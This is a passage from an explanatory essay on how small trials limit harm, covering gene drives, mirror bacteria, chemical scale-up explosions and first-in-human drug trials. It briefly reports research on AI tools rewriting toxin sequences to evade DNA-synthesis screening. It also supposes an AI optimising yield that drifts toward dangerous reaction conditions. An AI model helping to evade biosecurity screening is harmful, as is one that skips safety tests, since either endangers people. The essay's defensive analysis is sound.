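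A small release limits harm when *R* is below 1, because each released copy then leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) copies, counting itself. If *R* is 0.9, the average is ten, whatever the size of the release. A release a thousand times smaller therefore does about a thousandth of the damage.

When *R* is above 1 and the replicator establishes itself, a smaller release only delays the spread. A population that starts a thousand times smaller reaches any given size about ten doublings later, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For bacteria that double once a day, the delay is about ten days. The replicator eventually spreads as far as hosts, food or space allow, whatever the size of the release.

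The delay is useful if people notice the spread and can stop it. In the earlier five-stage example, managers who saw harm could protect everyone else by cancelling the next stage. With a replicator, cancelling the next release doesn't stop the copies that are already spreading.

Small trials can also make a replicator look safer than it is. Suppose testers release one copy at each of five isolated sites, and *R* is 1.1. There is a 38% chance that all five lines die out. If they do, the testers would probably conclude that the replicator can't survive in the wild, although it would almost certainly establish itself if they released a hundred copies.

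### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. To avoid slowing computers down, he had it check whether each one already had a copy and normally not install a second. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy, so Morris made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

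Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up until computers became very slow or crashed. A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Morris released one copy of his program, so he could hardly have started smaller. A trial on a few computers disconnected from the internet might have revealed his mistake. A faulty software update can also reach millions of machines, but it spreads only because its maker distributes it, so the maker can stop it from reaching more.

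### Gene drives and the phased pathway

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization estimate in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Some researchers hope to fight it with gene drives, genetic elements that an animal passes on to more than the usual half of its offspring. One kind would reduce mosquito numbers, and another would stop mosquitoes from transmitting the parasite.

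The branching process shows how a gene drive differs from an ordinary genetic change. In a stable population, each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average. It passes an ordinary gene to one of them on average, so *R* is 1, and any disadvantage the gene causes pushes *R* below 1. It passes a very effective drive to both, so *R* starts near 2, minus the effect of any disadvantage. Real mosquitoes vary widely in how many offspring they leave, which makes any single line of descent more likely to die out, but a trial would release enough mosquitoes to start many lines.

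The WHO recommends testing genetically modified mosquitoes in four phases. Researchers begin in laboratories and indoor cages, then make small releases in confined or isolated places. In the third phase, they run larger open trials and measure the effect on malaria. If a country then adopts the mosquitoes, monitoring continues as the fourth phase.

This sequence assumes that a small release stays small, but a release of a self-sustaining gene drive may not, as the people who would run the trials acknowledge. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) adapted the WHO pathway to drives that can spread from a few mosquitoes. It describes everything after the first phase as "a continuum of expanding releases", because the drive keeps spreading after releases stop and may be hard to remove. *Considerations for first field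 trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes drive developers, also calls a clear line between the second phase and later ones impractical.

James and colleagues therefore treat the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point. They take this approach from biological pest control, where people release a pest's natural enemies and may be unable to recall them. They still want the first field release to be small and as isolated as practicable. Isolation can help because a drive can cross a stretch of sea only if a mosquito carries it.

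One gene drive has already failed in cage tests. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* (Garrood, Cuber and colleagues, 2022) describes a drive that reduced female fertility in mosquitoes. Researchers started with half the caged mosquitoes carrying it, and within six generations 75–80% did. Then mutations that blocked the drive became more common and counteracted its spread. A later drive targeted a gene that tolerates few mutations. It reached every mosquito in the cage within 7 to 11 generations, and the population collapsed.

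The first failure did little harm, and it helped researchers choose a better target. But a cage holds too few mosquitoes to reliably reveal rare resistance mutations. If a mutation arises in one mosquito in a million, a cage of 1,000 followed for ten generations has only about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a wild population of many millions will almost certainly produce it. A cage also leaves out the animals that eat mosquitoes and the other species that might take the mosquitoes' place.

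### Self-limiting drives as a first step

Developers could start with a version that fades away. Some proposed drives would spread for a limited number of generations and then decline. Others would spread only where they were already common. Their *R* would be below 1 when they were rare, so a few mosquitoes that strayed into the next region would probably fail to establish the drive there. Developers could also release mosquitoes with a similar genetic change but no drive.

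Releases without a drive have worked well against other mosquitoes. Rosen, in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, reports that sustained releases of engineered males cut wild populations of a dengue-carrying species by 80% in the Cayman Islands and about 95% in Juazeiro, Brazil. But *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* (James and Santos, 2023) reports that the local population quickly recovered when releases of one such strain stopped. This dependence on repeated releases makes the mosquitoes safer to test but expensive to use, since someone has to keep breeding them.

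James and colleagues think a self-limiting first step could be useful for answering questions about a new kind of drive, testing it against local malaria parasites, and training staff at an unproven facility. But they also say this step would take time and money while people continued to die of malaria, and that it couldn't reproduce all the environmental effects of a drive that persists, which are the effects developers most need to understand.

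Threshold drives, which spread only where they are common, might allow a more realistic trial. Garrood and colleagues note that people could in theory reverse a threshold drive by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes, but they warn against assuming that it would stay local. When they wrote, nobody had developed such a drive in malaria mosquitoes.

People might also stop a self-sustaining drive after release. James and Santos think heavy use of insecticide could halt one in a small, isolated trial. Researchers have proposed genetic methods of blocking or replacing a drive, but by 2023 nobody had tested them adequately in living animals. James and Santos conclude that the best protection is a thorough risk assessment before release.

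### Field trials in 2026

Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild by March 2026, according to *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) by Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. Its earlier releases in Burkina Faso did not involve a drive. In 2019 researchers there released several thousand sterile modified males. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that on 11 August 2025 they released about 16,000 fertile males engineered to have almost exclusively male offspring.

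The authorities suspended the project later that month, although Target Malaria had obtained approval from two national agencies, an ethics committee and the villages concerned. The suspension could still limit the spread of the modification, because a modification without a gene drive should fade from the wild population. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, the suspension would have prevented further releases but would not have removed the drive from the wild population.

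This makes the first release of a self-sustaining drive a larger step than one would judge from the number of mosquitoes released. Earlier trials can show how far mosquitoes fly, how long they live and whether staff follow procedures. But the modifications in those trials had an *R* of at most about 1, while a drive has an *R* well above 1. Think Global Health adds that the mosquitoes could cross into countries that never agreed to the trial.

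Researchers in Tanzania have tested modified mosquitoes that block local malaria parasites, entirely under containment. Field trials will require further research, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with the University of California Malaria Initiative. In Uganda, Target Malaria was working with strains that carry no drive, and Think Global Health reported in August 2026 that Target Malaria had no releases planned.

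### Viruses designed by AI

The virus genomes that King and colleagues composed with AI are replicators too. The team built 285 of them, and 16 worked. If the designs were dangerous, that low success rate would offer little protection, since one working replicator may be enough to cause harm. At that rate, a batch of 50 designs has about a 94% chance of including at least one that works.

The choice of host provided the main protection. These viruses reproduce only inside bacteria they can infect, in this case *E. coli*. In a human cell their *R* is zero. If a tube had spilled, the viruses could have spread only where there were suitable bacteria.

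This limit held even if the AI had made mistakes, provided they did not change the kind of host the virus could infect. It is less reliable between strains of bacteria. King and colleagues showed that a mixture of their viruses could overcome resistance in three *E. coli* strains that the natural virus could not infect. This is useful for treating bacterial infections, but it also shows that a list of hosts drawn up before the experiment may be too short. Infecting human cells would be a far greater change, because bacterial and human cells differ so much.

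### Built-in dependence and kill switches

Designers can also try to limit an organism's spread by how they build it. They can make it dependent on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, or give it a kill switch, a genetic mechanism that kills it outside set conditions. Both safeguards are meant to keep *R* below 1 if the organism escapes.

Evolution works against both, because any cell that loses the safeguard can multiply where the others die. Suppose one cell in a billion has lost it through mutation. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so roughly 1,000 of them would lack it. If *R* is 2 for such cells in the wild, each one that escapes has an 80% chance of establishing itself.

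If a second safeguard fails independently at the same rate, we would expect only one cell in a million such litres to have lost both. But the two failures needn't happen at once. If the 1,000 cells that have lost the first safeguard grow into a population of billions, some of their descendants will probably lose the second.

Researchers can check much of this under containment, and they can run far more trials on replicators than on cars or drugs. A litre of bacteria provides about a trillion. If none of the cells survives without the special nutrient, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a trillion. That bound applies only to the conditions tested, and a field may contain a substitute for the nutrient that wasn't present in the laboratory.

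Human errors are harder to prevent than kill-switch failures. A technician may pick up the wrong tube and release a strain that never had a kill switch. If that happens once in 10,000 experiments, improving the kill switch from one failure in a billion to one in a trillion barely changes the total risk. Built-in safeguards are therefore worth adding to physical containment, but they can't justify creating an organism whose escape would be intolerable.

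### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds proteins from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life in small steps, so it would exist only if people built it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against creating them (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to eat it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

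Scientists who assessed the risks of mirror bacteria found the usual safeguards inadequate. Bacteria designed to depend on nutrients supplied in the lab could lose that dependence through evolution or human error, and accidents happen even in laboratories with the highest level of containment. Even if the safeguards worked, someone else could remove them or make a version without them. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The scientists also saw few benefits that other methods couldn't provide, so they recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed the danger to be much smaller.

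This advice still allows tests with harmless stand-ins. For example, researchers can study how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, which do not copy themselves. Such experiments could show whether the fear of weak immunity is justified, but they would reveal less about whether a whole mirror bacterium could find food and survive among competitors in soil or seawater.

Some scientists doubt the danger or object to the proposed response. AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, reports Dr. Perrin's criticism that the warning said too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs that might help. According to slides published by the National Academies, the proposed hazards rest mostly on the suppositions that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognize it. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University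 in China, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He considers a broad moratorium on early research premature, and in *Mirror Life* he compares it to banning alternating current before electrification.

Zhu's objection is mainly about how much research to restrict now. Adamala and colleagues would also let work on mirror molecules continue, but would stop production of complete sets of components for building a cell. Perrin's objection concerns the hazard more directly. If immune systems and existing drugs work well against the bacterium, *R* could be below 1 in people, and an infected worker would not start an epidemic. But the bacterium might still spread in soil or in other species.

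The reports published in 2026 have not settled how serious the threat from mirror life is. National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a workshop proceedings, records participants' views, not presented as a consensus, that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that natural barriers may prevent anyone from making a mirror organism. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) gives the warning more weight. It says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, that only a few existing antibiotics would work, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

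The uncertainty supports indirect research, but it is a poor reason to make a mirror bacterium. The most direct way to measure its *R* in the wild would be to release some, and if *R* were above 1, the release could start the disaster. Forgoing mirror bacteria also gives up less than forgoing gene drives, which might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year.

There is probably still time to decide, because WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria, but they warned that a concerted effort, possibly with help from AI, might bring it sooner. They want funders to refuse to fund such work and governments to follow with binding rules. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments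 had not set out policies on mirror life by the end of July 2026.

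## Smaller versions and what changes with size

A chemical reaction, unlike a microbe, doesn't copy itself, so running it in a smaller vessel limits the damage. It is harder to predict from the small vessel how a large one will behave, because the two have to be similar in every way that matters, and changing the size nearly always makes them differ in at least one.

### Similarity and dimensionless numbers

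Engineers check for similarity with dimensionless numbers, which are ratios whose units cancel out. If a model has the same shape as the full-size version and the same value for every relevant ratio, it behaves the same way, and engineers can convert measurements on the model into predictions for the full-size version.

A scale model usually can't match every ratio that governs how the full-size design behaves. Take a ship 100 metres long that travels at 10 metres per second, and a model of it 4 metres long. The waves a ship makes depend on *v*/√(*gL*), where *v* is its speed, *L* its length and *g* the strength of gravity. The friction depends on *vL*/*ν*, where *ν* measures how thick the liquid is. Because the model is 25 times shorter, it has to travel at 2 metres per second to match the waves but 250 metres per second to match the friction. Both would match at 2 metres per second in a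 liquid 125 times thinner than water, but no ordinary liquid is that thin.

Naval engineers testing a model ship generally match the waves and calculate the friction separately. They can do this because they know which ratio the model doesn't match and understand friction well enough to correct for it, but people testing an AI's design may not know which ratios matter.

### Heat in a larger vessel

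For a reaction that gives off heat, one important ratio is the time the vessel takes to lose heat divided by the time the reaction takes to produce it. The reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, but the heat escapes only through the surface.

This difference proved fatal at T2 Laboratories, a small firm in Jacksonville, Florida. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how T2 developed a gasoline additive in a one-litre reactor and then produced it in one that held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two had the same shape, the large reactor was about 21 times as wide, because 21³ is about 9,300. Its surface was only 21², or 441, times as large, so each litre had about 1/21 as much surface through which to lose heat.

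Engineers can add cooling coils or slow the reaction down, but then the large version differs from the small one in another way. Stirring the large reactor as quickly as the small one would also take roughly 441 times as much power per litre, so engineers normally accept slower mixing, which leaves some of the liquid hotter or more concentrated than the rest. Still, most of the risks of scale-up, the move from laboratory to production size, come from changes in how heat escapes, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Safety by Design*.

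### Thermal runaway

Heat loss matters so much because a reacting mixture's rate of heat production rises exponentially with temperature, while the vessel's rate of heat removal rises only linearly. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016) describes this mismatch in a review of 90 accidents.

Suppose a reaction produces 10 watts of heat per litre at 80°C, and this output doubles with every 10°C rise. The vessel is surrounded by cooling water at 20°C. A one-litre flask can lose 5 watts for each degree its contents are hotter than the water, while a 9,300-litre reactor can lose about a twenty-first as much per litre.

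| Temperature | Heat produced (watts per litre) | Most the flask can lose | Most the reactor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 10 | 300 | 14 |
| 90°C | 20 | 350 | 17 |
| 110°C | 80 | 450 | 21 |
| 130°C | 320 | 550 | 26 |
| 140°C | 640 | 600 | 29 |

With full cooling, the flask can recover from any temperature up to about 139°C. The reactor can recover only up to about 87°C, although the recipe and the cooling water are the same. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Technical Process Safety Seminar* marks this limit as an unstable point. Just below it the mixture cools down again, but above it the mixture heats itself faster and faster, which is thermal runaway. A chemist who works at 80°C in the flask has a margin of 59°C and would have no reason to suspect that the reactor's margin is only 7°C.

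Runaway also leaves little time to respond. If cooling fails completely while this mixture is warming by 1°C a minute, the next 10°C take about 7 minutes and the 10°C after that less than 4. The reaction reaches its maximum rate in about 14 minutes, unless the ingredients run out first. Engineers call this interval the time to maximum rate. An operator who spends the first ten minutes checking whether the thermometer is faulty has about four minutes left to act.

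A mixture may also undergo more than one reaction, each of which begins to release noticeable heat at its own onset temperature. In 1998 a runaway reaction at a dye factory in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers. The intended reaction started at 38°C but became hot enough to reach 195°C, the temperature at which the dye itself begins to decompose. According to the European Commission, the parent company's researchers had found both temperatures, but nobody had told the factory about the second one.

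### T2 Laboratories

One of T2's two owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in the one-litre reactor in 2000 and 2001 to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. He saw no violent heating. The reactor occasionally needed heating and never needed cooling, as expected of a vessel that loses heat so easily. It never got hotter than 193°C. One of the ingredients starts to react violently with the solvent at about 199°C, which is only about 22°C above the normal production temperature.

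The first full-size batch, in January 2004, unexpectedly released heat in its first step, so T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction went out of control in the fifth batch, and the tenth batch overheated. The owners could not isolate the cause because they had changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches. After the eleventh, they told their investors that production had started successfully.

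In July 2005, at Batch 42, T2 increased the batch size by a third. The same cooling jacket and pressure-relief pipe then had to handle a third more reacting material. CSB found no record of any new analysis, but the later fire destroyed T2's documents on those batches, which weakens the evidence that none was done. Cooling depended on a single supply of city water, with no backup that the operator could use quickly. T2 did no preventive maintenance on the cooling system, and a drain valve had already failed at least once.

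On 19 December 2007 the company was making its 175th batch. At 1:23 p.m. the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, 28 of them members of the public working nearby.

By the rule of three, 174 batches without an explosion could not have ruled out a rate of one explosion in 58 batches. T2's record was even less informative because cooling had presumably worked in nearly all of those batches, so they provided very little evidence about what would happen when it failed.

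### Small tests that find the hazard

CSB's own experiments suggest that a one-litre test could have revealed the danger. Its investigators tested T2's recipe in a 116-millilitre cell, less than an eighth the size of T2's test reactor. The cell loses very little heat through its walls, so its contents heat up much as they would in a large tank. When the cell was open, evaporation carried heat away and the pressure stayed below 7 bar. When it was sealed, the second reaction heated the mixture at up to 1,300°C per minute, the pressure passed 100 bar and the cell burst.

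A smaller test therefore revealed what 110 larger ones had missed, because the investigators had matched the ratio that mattered and let the temperature rise. CSB also used the results to assess the production reactor's safety disc, which opened at about 28 bar. It calculated that a disc with that setting, whatever its size, would probably have been useless once the second reaction began, but that a disc of the existing size set to open at about 5 bar would probably have prevented that reaction from starting.

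Measuring the heat of a reaction in this way is called reaction calorimetry. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says chemists can begin with screening tests on a few milligrams, which show the temperature at which the materials decompose. They then use an adiabatic calorimeter, which lets almost no heat escape, to measure how fast heat and gas would build up in a runaway reaction. HSE also expects companies to work out which failures could cause a runaway, such as a loss of cooling or stirring. It regards theoretical calculations as a useful start but no substitute for testing, which is a good reason to test an AI's prediction that a reaction will stay cool.

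Calorimetry protects people only if a company tests the right recipes and its staff remember the results. In 2012 a company that made caramel colouring in Louisville, Kentucky, tested the product it considered most hazardous. When heated in a closed container, the ingredients became much hotter and produced a lot of gas. The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made this product, but it never tested any other recipe or found out which ingredient was responsible.

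In 2021 the company installed two more reactors, copying the relief system of an older reactor that still had a small valve. One of them exploded in November 2024 while making a different product, after a vent valve failed shut. Two workers died. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) traces the explosion to the decomposition of a sugar ingredient and finds that the relief system needed to be four times larger. When CSB's investigators tested the sugar alone, it behaved much like the recipe from 2012.

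### Pilot plants and Concept Sciences

A pilot plant is a small version of the whole production line. It can reveal problems that a calorimeter can't, such as residues that build up over many batches, pumps that warm the liquid, or steps that workers tend to do in the wrong order. But it still loses heat more easily than the factory will, and its results apply to the factory only if the factory follows the same procedure.

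MFG Chemical, in Dalton, Georgia, made three test batches in a 30-gallon reactor. Workers added the main ingredients gradually in the first two batches and all at once in the third, which they easily kept below 10°C. In April 2004 they again added everything at once, this time in a 4,000-gallon reactor with about a fifth as much cooling surface per litre. Their instructions gave no temperature limit. The reaction in this first production batch ran out of control and released a toxic cloud, and 154 people went to hospital for decontamination and treatment. CSB (2006) found that MFG had run its earlier laboratory tests only to improve the yield and reduce the cost.

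Adding an ingredient slowly limits harm as well as controlling temperature. If it reacts as fast as it goes in, the reactor never holds much unreacted material, so little more heat can be released if cooling fails. Synthron, a manufacturer in North Carolina, lost some of this protection in 2006 while filling an order slightly larger than its usual batch. Managers added all of the extra ingredient at the start, which more than doubled the rate at which the mixture released energy. CSB's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) records one death and 14 injuries.

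At Concept Sciences, near Allentown, Pennsylvania, the early work did reveal the hazard. The company wanted to sell concentrated hydroxylamine, a chemical that helps clean computer chips. It began laboratory experiments in 1997 and was running a 10-gallon pilot plant by early 1998. CSB's *The Explosion at Concept Sciences* (2002) concludes that managers learned during the pilot work that the liquid could explode at concentrations above about 70%. They may have known earlier, since the company's safety data sheet gives this warning and is dated October 1997.

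The company nevertheless designed a production process that raised the concentration of the liquid in its main tank above 85%. On 19 February 1999, during the first commercial batch, workers recorded 86%. About an hour later the tank exploded, killing four of the company's employees and a manager at the business next door and injuring 14 people. The company had installed none of the remote control, blowout walls or shielding suggested in a one-page safety review. A formal readiness review might have led someone to compare the data sheet with the design.

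More experience at full size would not necessarily have helped. Nissin, the Japanese company that first sold such solutions in the 1980s, used a similar process, and in June 2000 its plant exploded too, killing four people.

All these cases come from accident investigations, which leave out companies whose small tests worked, so the cases can't show how often scale-up goes wrong. They do show that plants can fail for quite different reasons after small-scale testing. T2 never ran the test that mattered, while Concept Sciences knew about the danger and built the plant anyway.

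### Testing on harmless stand-ins

Testers can also reduce a hazard by replacing the dangerous material with a harmless one. How well the test represents the real design then depends on whether the two materials behave alike. This is often harder to judge than the effect of size, because there may be no rule like the square-cube law for calculating the difference.

A recent example involves companies that make DNA to order, which use software to check whether a customer is asking for the sequence of a dangerous protein. Researchers showed on computers that AI tools could rewrite such sequences so that the software might miss them. Developers have since reduced this weakness. The study left open whether the rewritten proteins would work, and making dangerous proteins to find out would have created the hazard that the researchers were worried about.

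Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested rewritten versions of safe proteins in place of dangerous ones. The rewritten proteins could lose their activity even when their predicted shape was nearly the same as the original's. The team concluded that the AI systems of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection.

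How far this reassures us about toxins depends on whether they tolerate rewriting about as well as the safe proteins did. Some proteins keep working after many changes and others stop after one, so a toxin could be easier to rewrite than any of the safe proteins tested. Testers can partly check this by using many different kinds of safe protein. If nearly all of them respond alike, a toxin probably will too, but if they vary widely, the average is a poor guide to any particular toxin.

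An unreliable method can still succeed if it is tried often enough. One that fails 99 times in 100 has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. But Ikonomova and colleagues found that checking whether rewritten proteins work takes a lot of time, skill and money, which would hinder anyone trying to find one that does. Their conclusion also applies only to the AI systems they tested. They offer their safe proteins as a benchmark so that others can repeat the test as the systems improve.

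A stand-in is more convincing when testers can say which property they are relying on. For example, water can reveal leaks because leaks depend mostly on pressure and the state of the pipes, but it would be a poor choice for testing corrosion.

### When an AI chooses the experiments

In an automated laboratory, software can propose a recipe, have robots carry it out and use the result to choose the next one. Suppose the company with the solvent process lets an AI search for the best yield this way, using vials that hold one millilitre. Per litre of contents, each vial has about 210 times as much surface as a reactor the size of T2's, so the robots could run thousands of experiments without any vial becoming noticeably warm.

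The search could also make the problem worse. Hotter and more concentrated mixtures often react faster, so an AI rewarded for speed and yield may move towards the conditions in which a large reactor would run away, even if it intends no harm. The chemists at T2 and MFG were also looking for a good yield, and their successful tests were not evidence of safety.

Automation could also make the remedy cheaper. Screening tests need only a few milligrams, so the laboratory could test every promising recipe, not just the one someone considers most hazardous, as happened in Louisville. Before anyone makes a larger amount, an adiabatic test could show what the mixture does when cooling fails. The AI should not be able to skip these tests or choose their conditions, for the same reason that Göpfert and colleagues don't want a system to validate its own designs. Chemists should set the upper test temperature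 well above the planned operating temperature, since T2's tests stopped only a few degrees too low.

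## Trials in people: first doses, sentinels and delayed harm

A patient can't be scaled down like a chemical reactor, so drug developers limit harm by giving small doses to a few people and waiting for effects to appear. Each precaution depends on a guess about what the drug will do.

### Three phases of trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before a company may sell it. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual sequence. Phase 1 gives the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses they tolerate and how the body handles it. Phase 2 gives it to more people, typically up to a few hundred patients, to learn about side effects and get a first idea of whether it works. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients take the new drug, a placebo or standard treatment, so researchers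 can compare the results.

Phase 1 trials are very small. Those in the European Union since 2005 have averaged about 21 participants, calculated from totals in Brennan (2016), *EMA Revises Guideline on First-in-Human Trials*. Researchers usually give one group, or cohort, a low dose, then give a new cohort a higher one. The first cohorts take single doses, and later cohorts take the drug every day.

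The boundaries between phases can blur. One phase 1 trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab grew to more than 1,200 patients because its developers kept adding cohorts as the results came in. Melanoma patients got an effective drug within three years of the trial's start, but a trial that grows this way has fewer natural points to stop and think.

### Choosing the first dose

Developers have two main ways to choose the first human dose. In the first, toxicologists find the highest dose that does no visible harm to a suitable animal species, estimate the dose that would expose a person to the same degree, and divide by a safety factor. In the second, pharmacologists measure the drug's intended action on human cells and estimate the smallest dose that would have any effect in a person.

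The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) allows either starting point, depending on how well the animal results are likely to apply to people. It says healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug would begin to have its intended effect.

A safety factor protects people only if it is larger than the difference in sensitivity between them and the animals, and nobody knows that difference before the trial. Developers could start at even lower doses. But the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) says that starting with minute doses and raising them in minute steps would add years to drug development, and that the public probably does not want this.

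### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that switched on T cells, which direct much of the immune response. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to treat autoimmune disease and leukaemia. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). TeGenero chose a first human dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of the monkeys' dose.

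On 13 March 2006, at a private trial unit in a London hospital, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The infusions began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues took over the men's care and described the case in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Five of the six developed severe headaches, typically after an hour. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours, and within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. All six survived, though one spent three weeks in intensive care.

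Scientists took six years to work out fully why the animal tests had misled them. The monkeys had seemed a good choice because the antibody binds to their T cells as strongly as to human ones. Emens and colleagues explain that the antibody acts on a molecule called CD28. In people, a type of experienced T cell that lives in the tissues keeps its CD28, and these cells released the cytokines. In these monkeys, the same type of cell loses CD28 as it matures, so the antibody had nothing to act on. Laboratory rodents have few such cells because they live in clean cages and meet few infections.

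A test on human blood cells had also shown no reaction. Cells circulating in the blood lose a low level of activation that the antibody needs, but they regain it if researchers grow them packed closely together before testing. Results from cells prepared this way suggest that a dose based on the smallest expected effect would have been 200 times lower than the one the men received. The developers didn't have that test in 2006, but they could still have estimated how much of the men's CD28 the antibody would occupy, because that estimate doesn't depend on seeing a reaction in a dish.

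### How one sentinel would have helped

Sentinel dosing means giving a new drug to one or two people and observing them before treating the rest of the group. How many people it protects depends on two times. Suppose that people start treatment at equal intervals *g*, and that harm becomes visible in the first person after a time *L*. By then, about

1 + *L*/*g*

people have started. In London *L* was about 60 minutes and *g* was 10, which gives seven. This is close to what happened, since the sixth dose of the drug went in at 9 a.m., an hour after the first infusion. If the researchers had waited a day after the first man, he would have been in intensive care before anyone else was due, and probably only he would have fallen ill.

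Nobody had chosen the ten-minute gap between doses for safety, and the information sheet told volunteers that the unit would stagger the doses "for practical reasons". The Royal Statistical Society found that neither the medical assessor at the British regulator nor the ethics committee had questioned the timing, although the application mentioned a possible cytokine reaction. An immunologist had considered the risk of such a reaction low.

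A sentinel has to receive the actual drug. In London, one of the first four volunteers got a placebo of salt water. If the order had been random, the first man would have had a 1 in 4 chance of getting it and staying well. The European Medicines Agency now suggests treating one person with the drug and another with the placebo at the same time, which keeps the allocation secret and ensures that the wait before the next doses tests the drug.

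A sentinel is most useful when people are unsure about the drug itself. The Royal Statistical Society illustrates this with a researcher who is 99% sure that a drug seriously harms only 1 person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it harms 8 in 10. The chance of harm to the first volunteer is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

If the first volunteer is harmed, the drug is very probably the dangerous kind, and the second volunteer's chance of harm rises to about 71%. If the drug were known to harm 9 people in 1,000, that chance would stay at 0.9%.

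Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials with six people each. Under either assumption, about 54 people are harmed if everyone in each trial takes the drug at once. If the researchers instead treat one person first and stop if that person is harmed, the number falls to about 22 for the uncertain drugs but hardly changes for the drugs with a known risk. An untested drug is more like the uncertain drugs, because what people don't know about it applies to every volunteer.

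This has sometimes worked. *Recombinant T-Cell Receptor Ligand (RTL) for Treatment of Multiple Sclerosis* describes a trial in which researchers stopped the 200-milligram cohort after two of the three people on the drug reacted badly to the infusion. They tried again at 100 milligrams, and when the first person had a similar reaction, they treated nobody else in that cohort.

The precautions are now often more elaborate. *First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity* (Esen, Fischer-Herr and colleagues, 2024) describes a German trial of a COVID-19 vaccine in cohorts of 12. In each cohort, the researchers vaccinated one person and waited 48 hours. They then vaccinated two more, at least four hours apart, followed by another four, and waited another 48 hours before vaccinating the last five. No serious harm occurred.

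### BIA 10-2474

In a trial ten years after the one in London, a sentinel watched for a day would have noticed no ill effects. The trial tested BIA 10-2474, a painkiller candidate from the Portuguese company Bial that blocked an enzyme called FAAH. By early January 2016, researchers had given it to 84 healthy volunteers, in single doses of up to 100 milligrams and in daily doses of up to 20 milligrams for ten days. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) records no severe adverse events among them.

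In the next cohort, in Rennes in western France, six men took 50 milligrams of the drug a day and two took a placebo. On the fifth day, 10 January, one of the six fell ill and went into hospital. The next morning the staff gave the other five another dose. According to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016), all six ended up in hospital, one died and four suffered brain damage.

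By the fifth day each man had taken a total of 250 milligrams, more than anyone before him. Earlier volunteers on the highest daily dose had taken 200 milligrams over ten days. In March 2016 an expert committee convened by the French medicines agency, ANSM, concluded that blocking FAAH did not fully explain the harm (*Summary of conclusions*, 2016). Later laboratory work found that the drug also blocks several related enzymes that a safer FAAH drug does not block.

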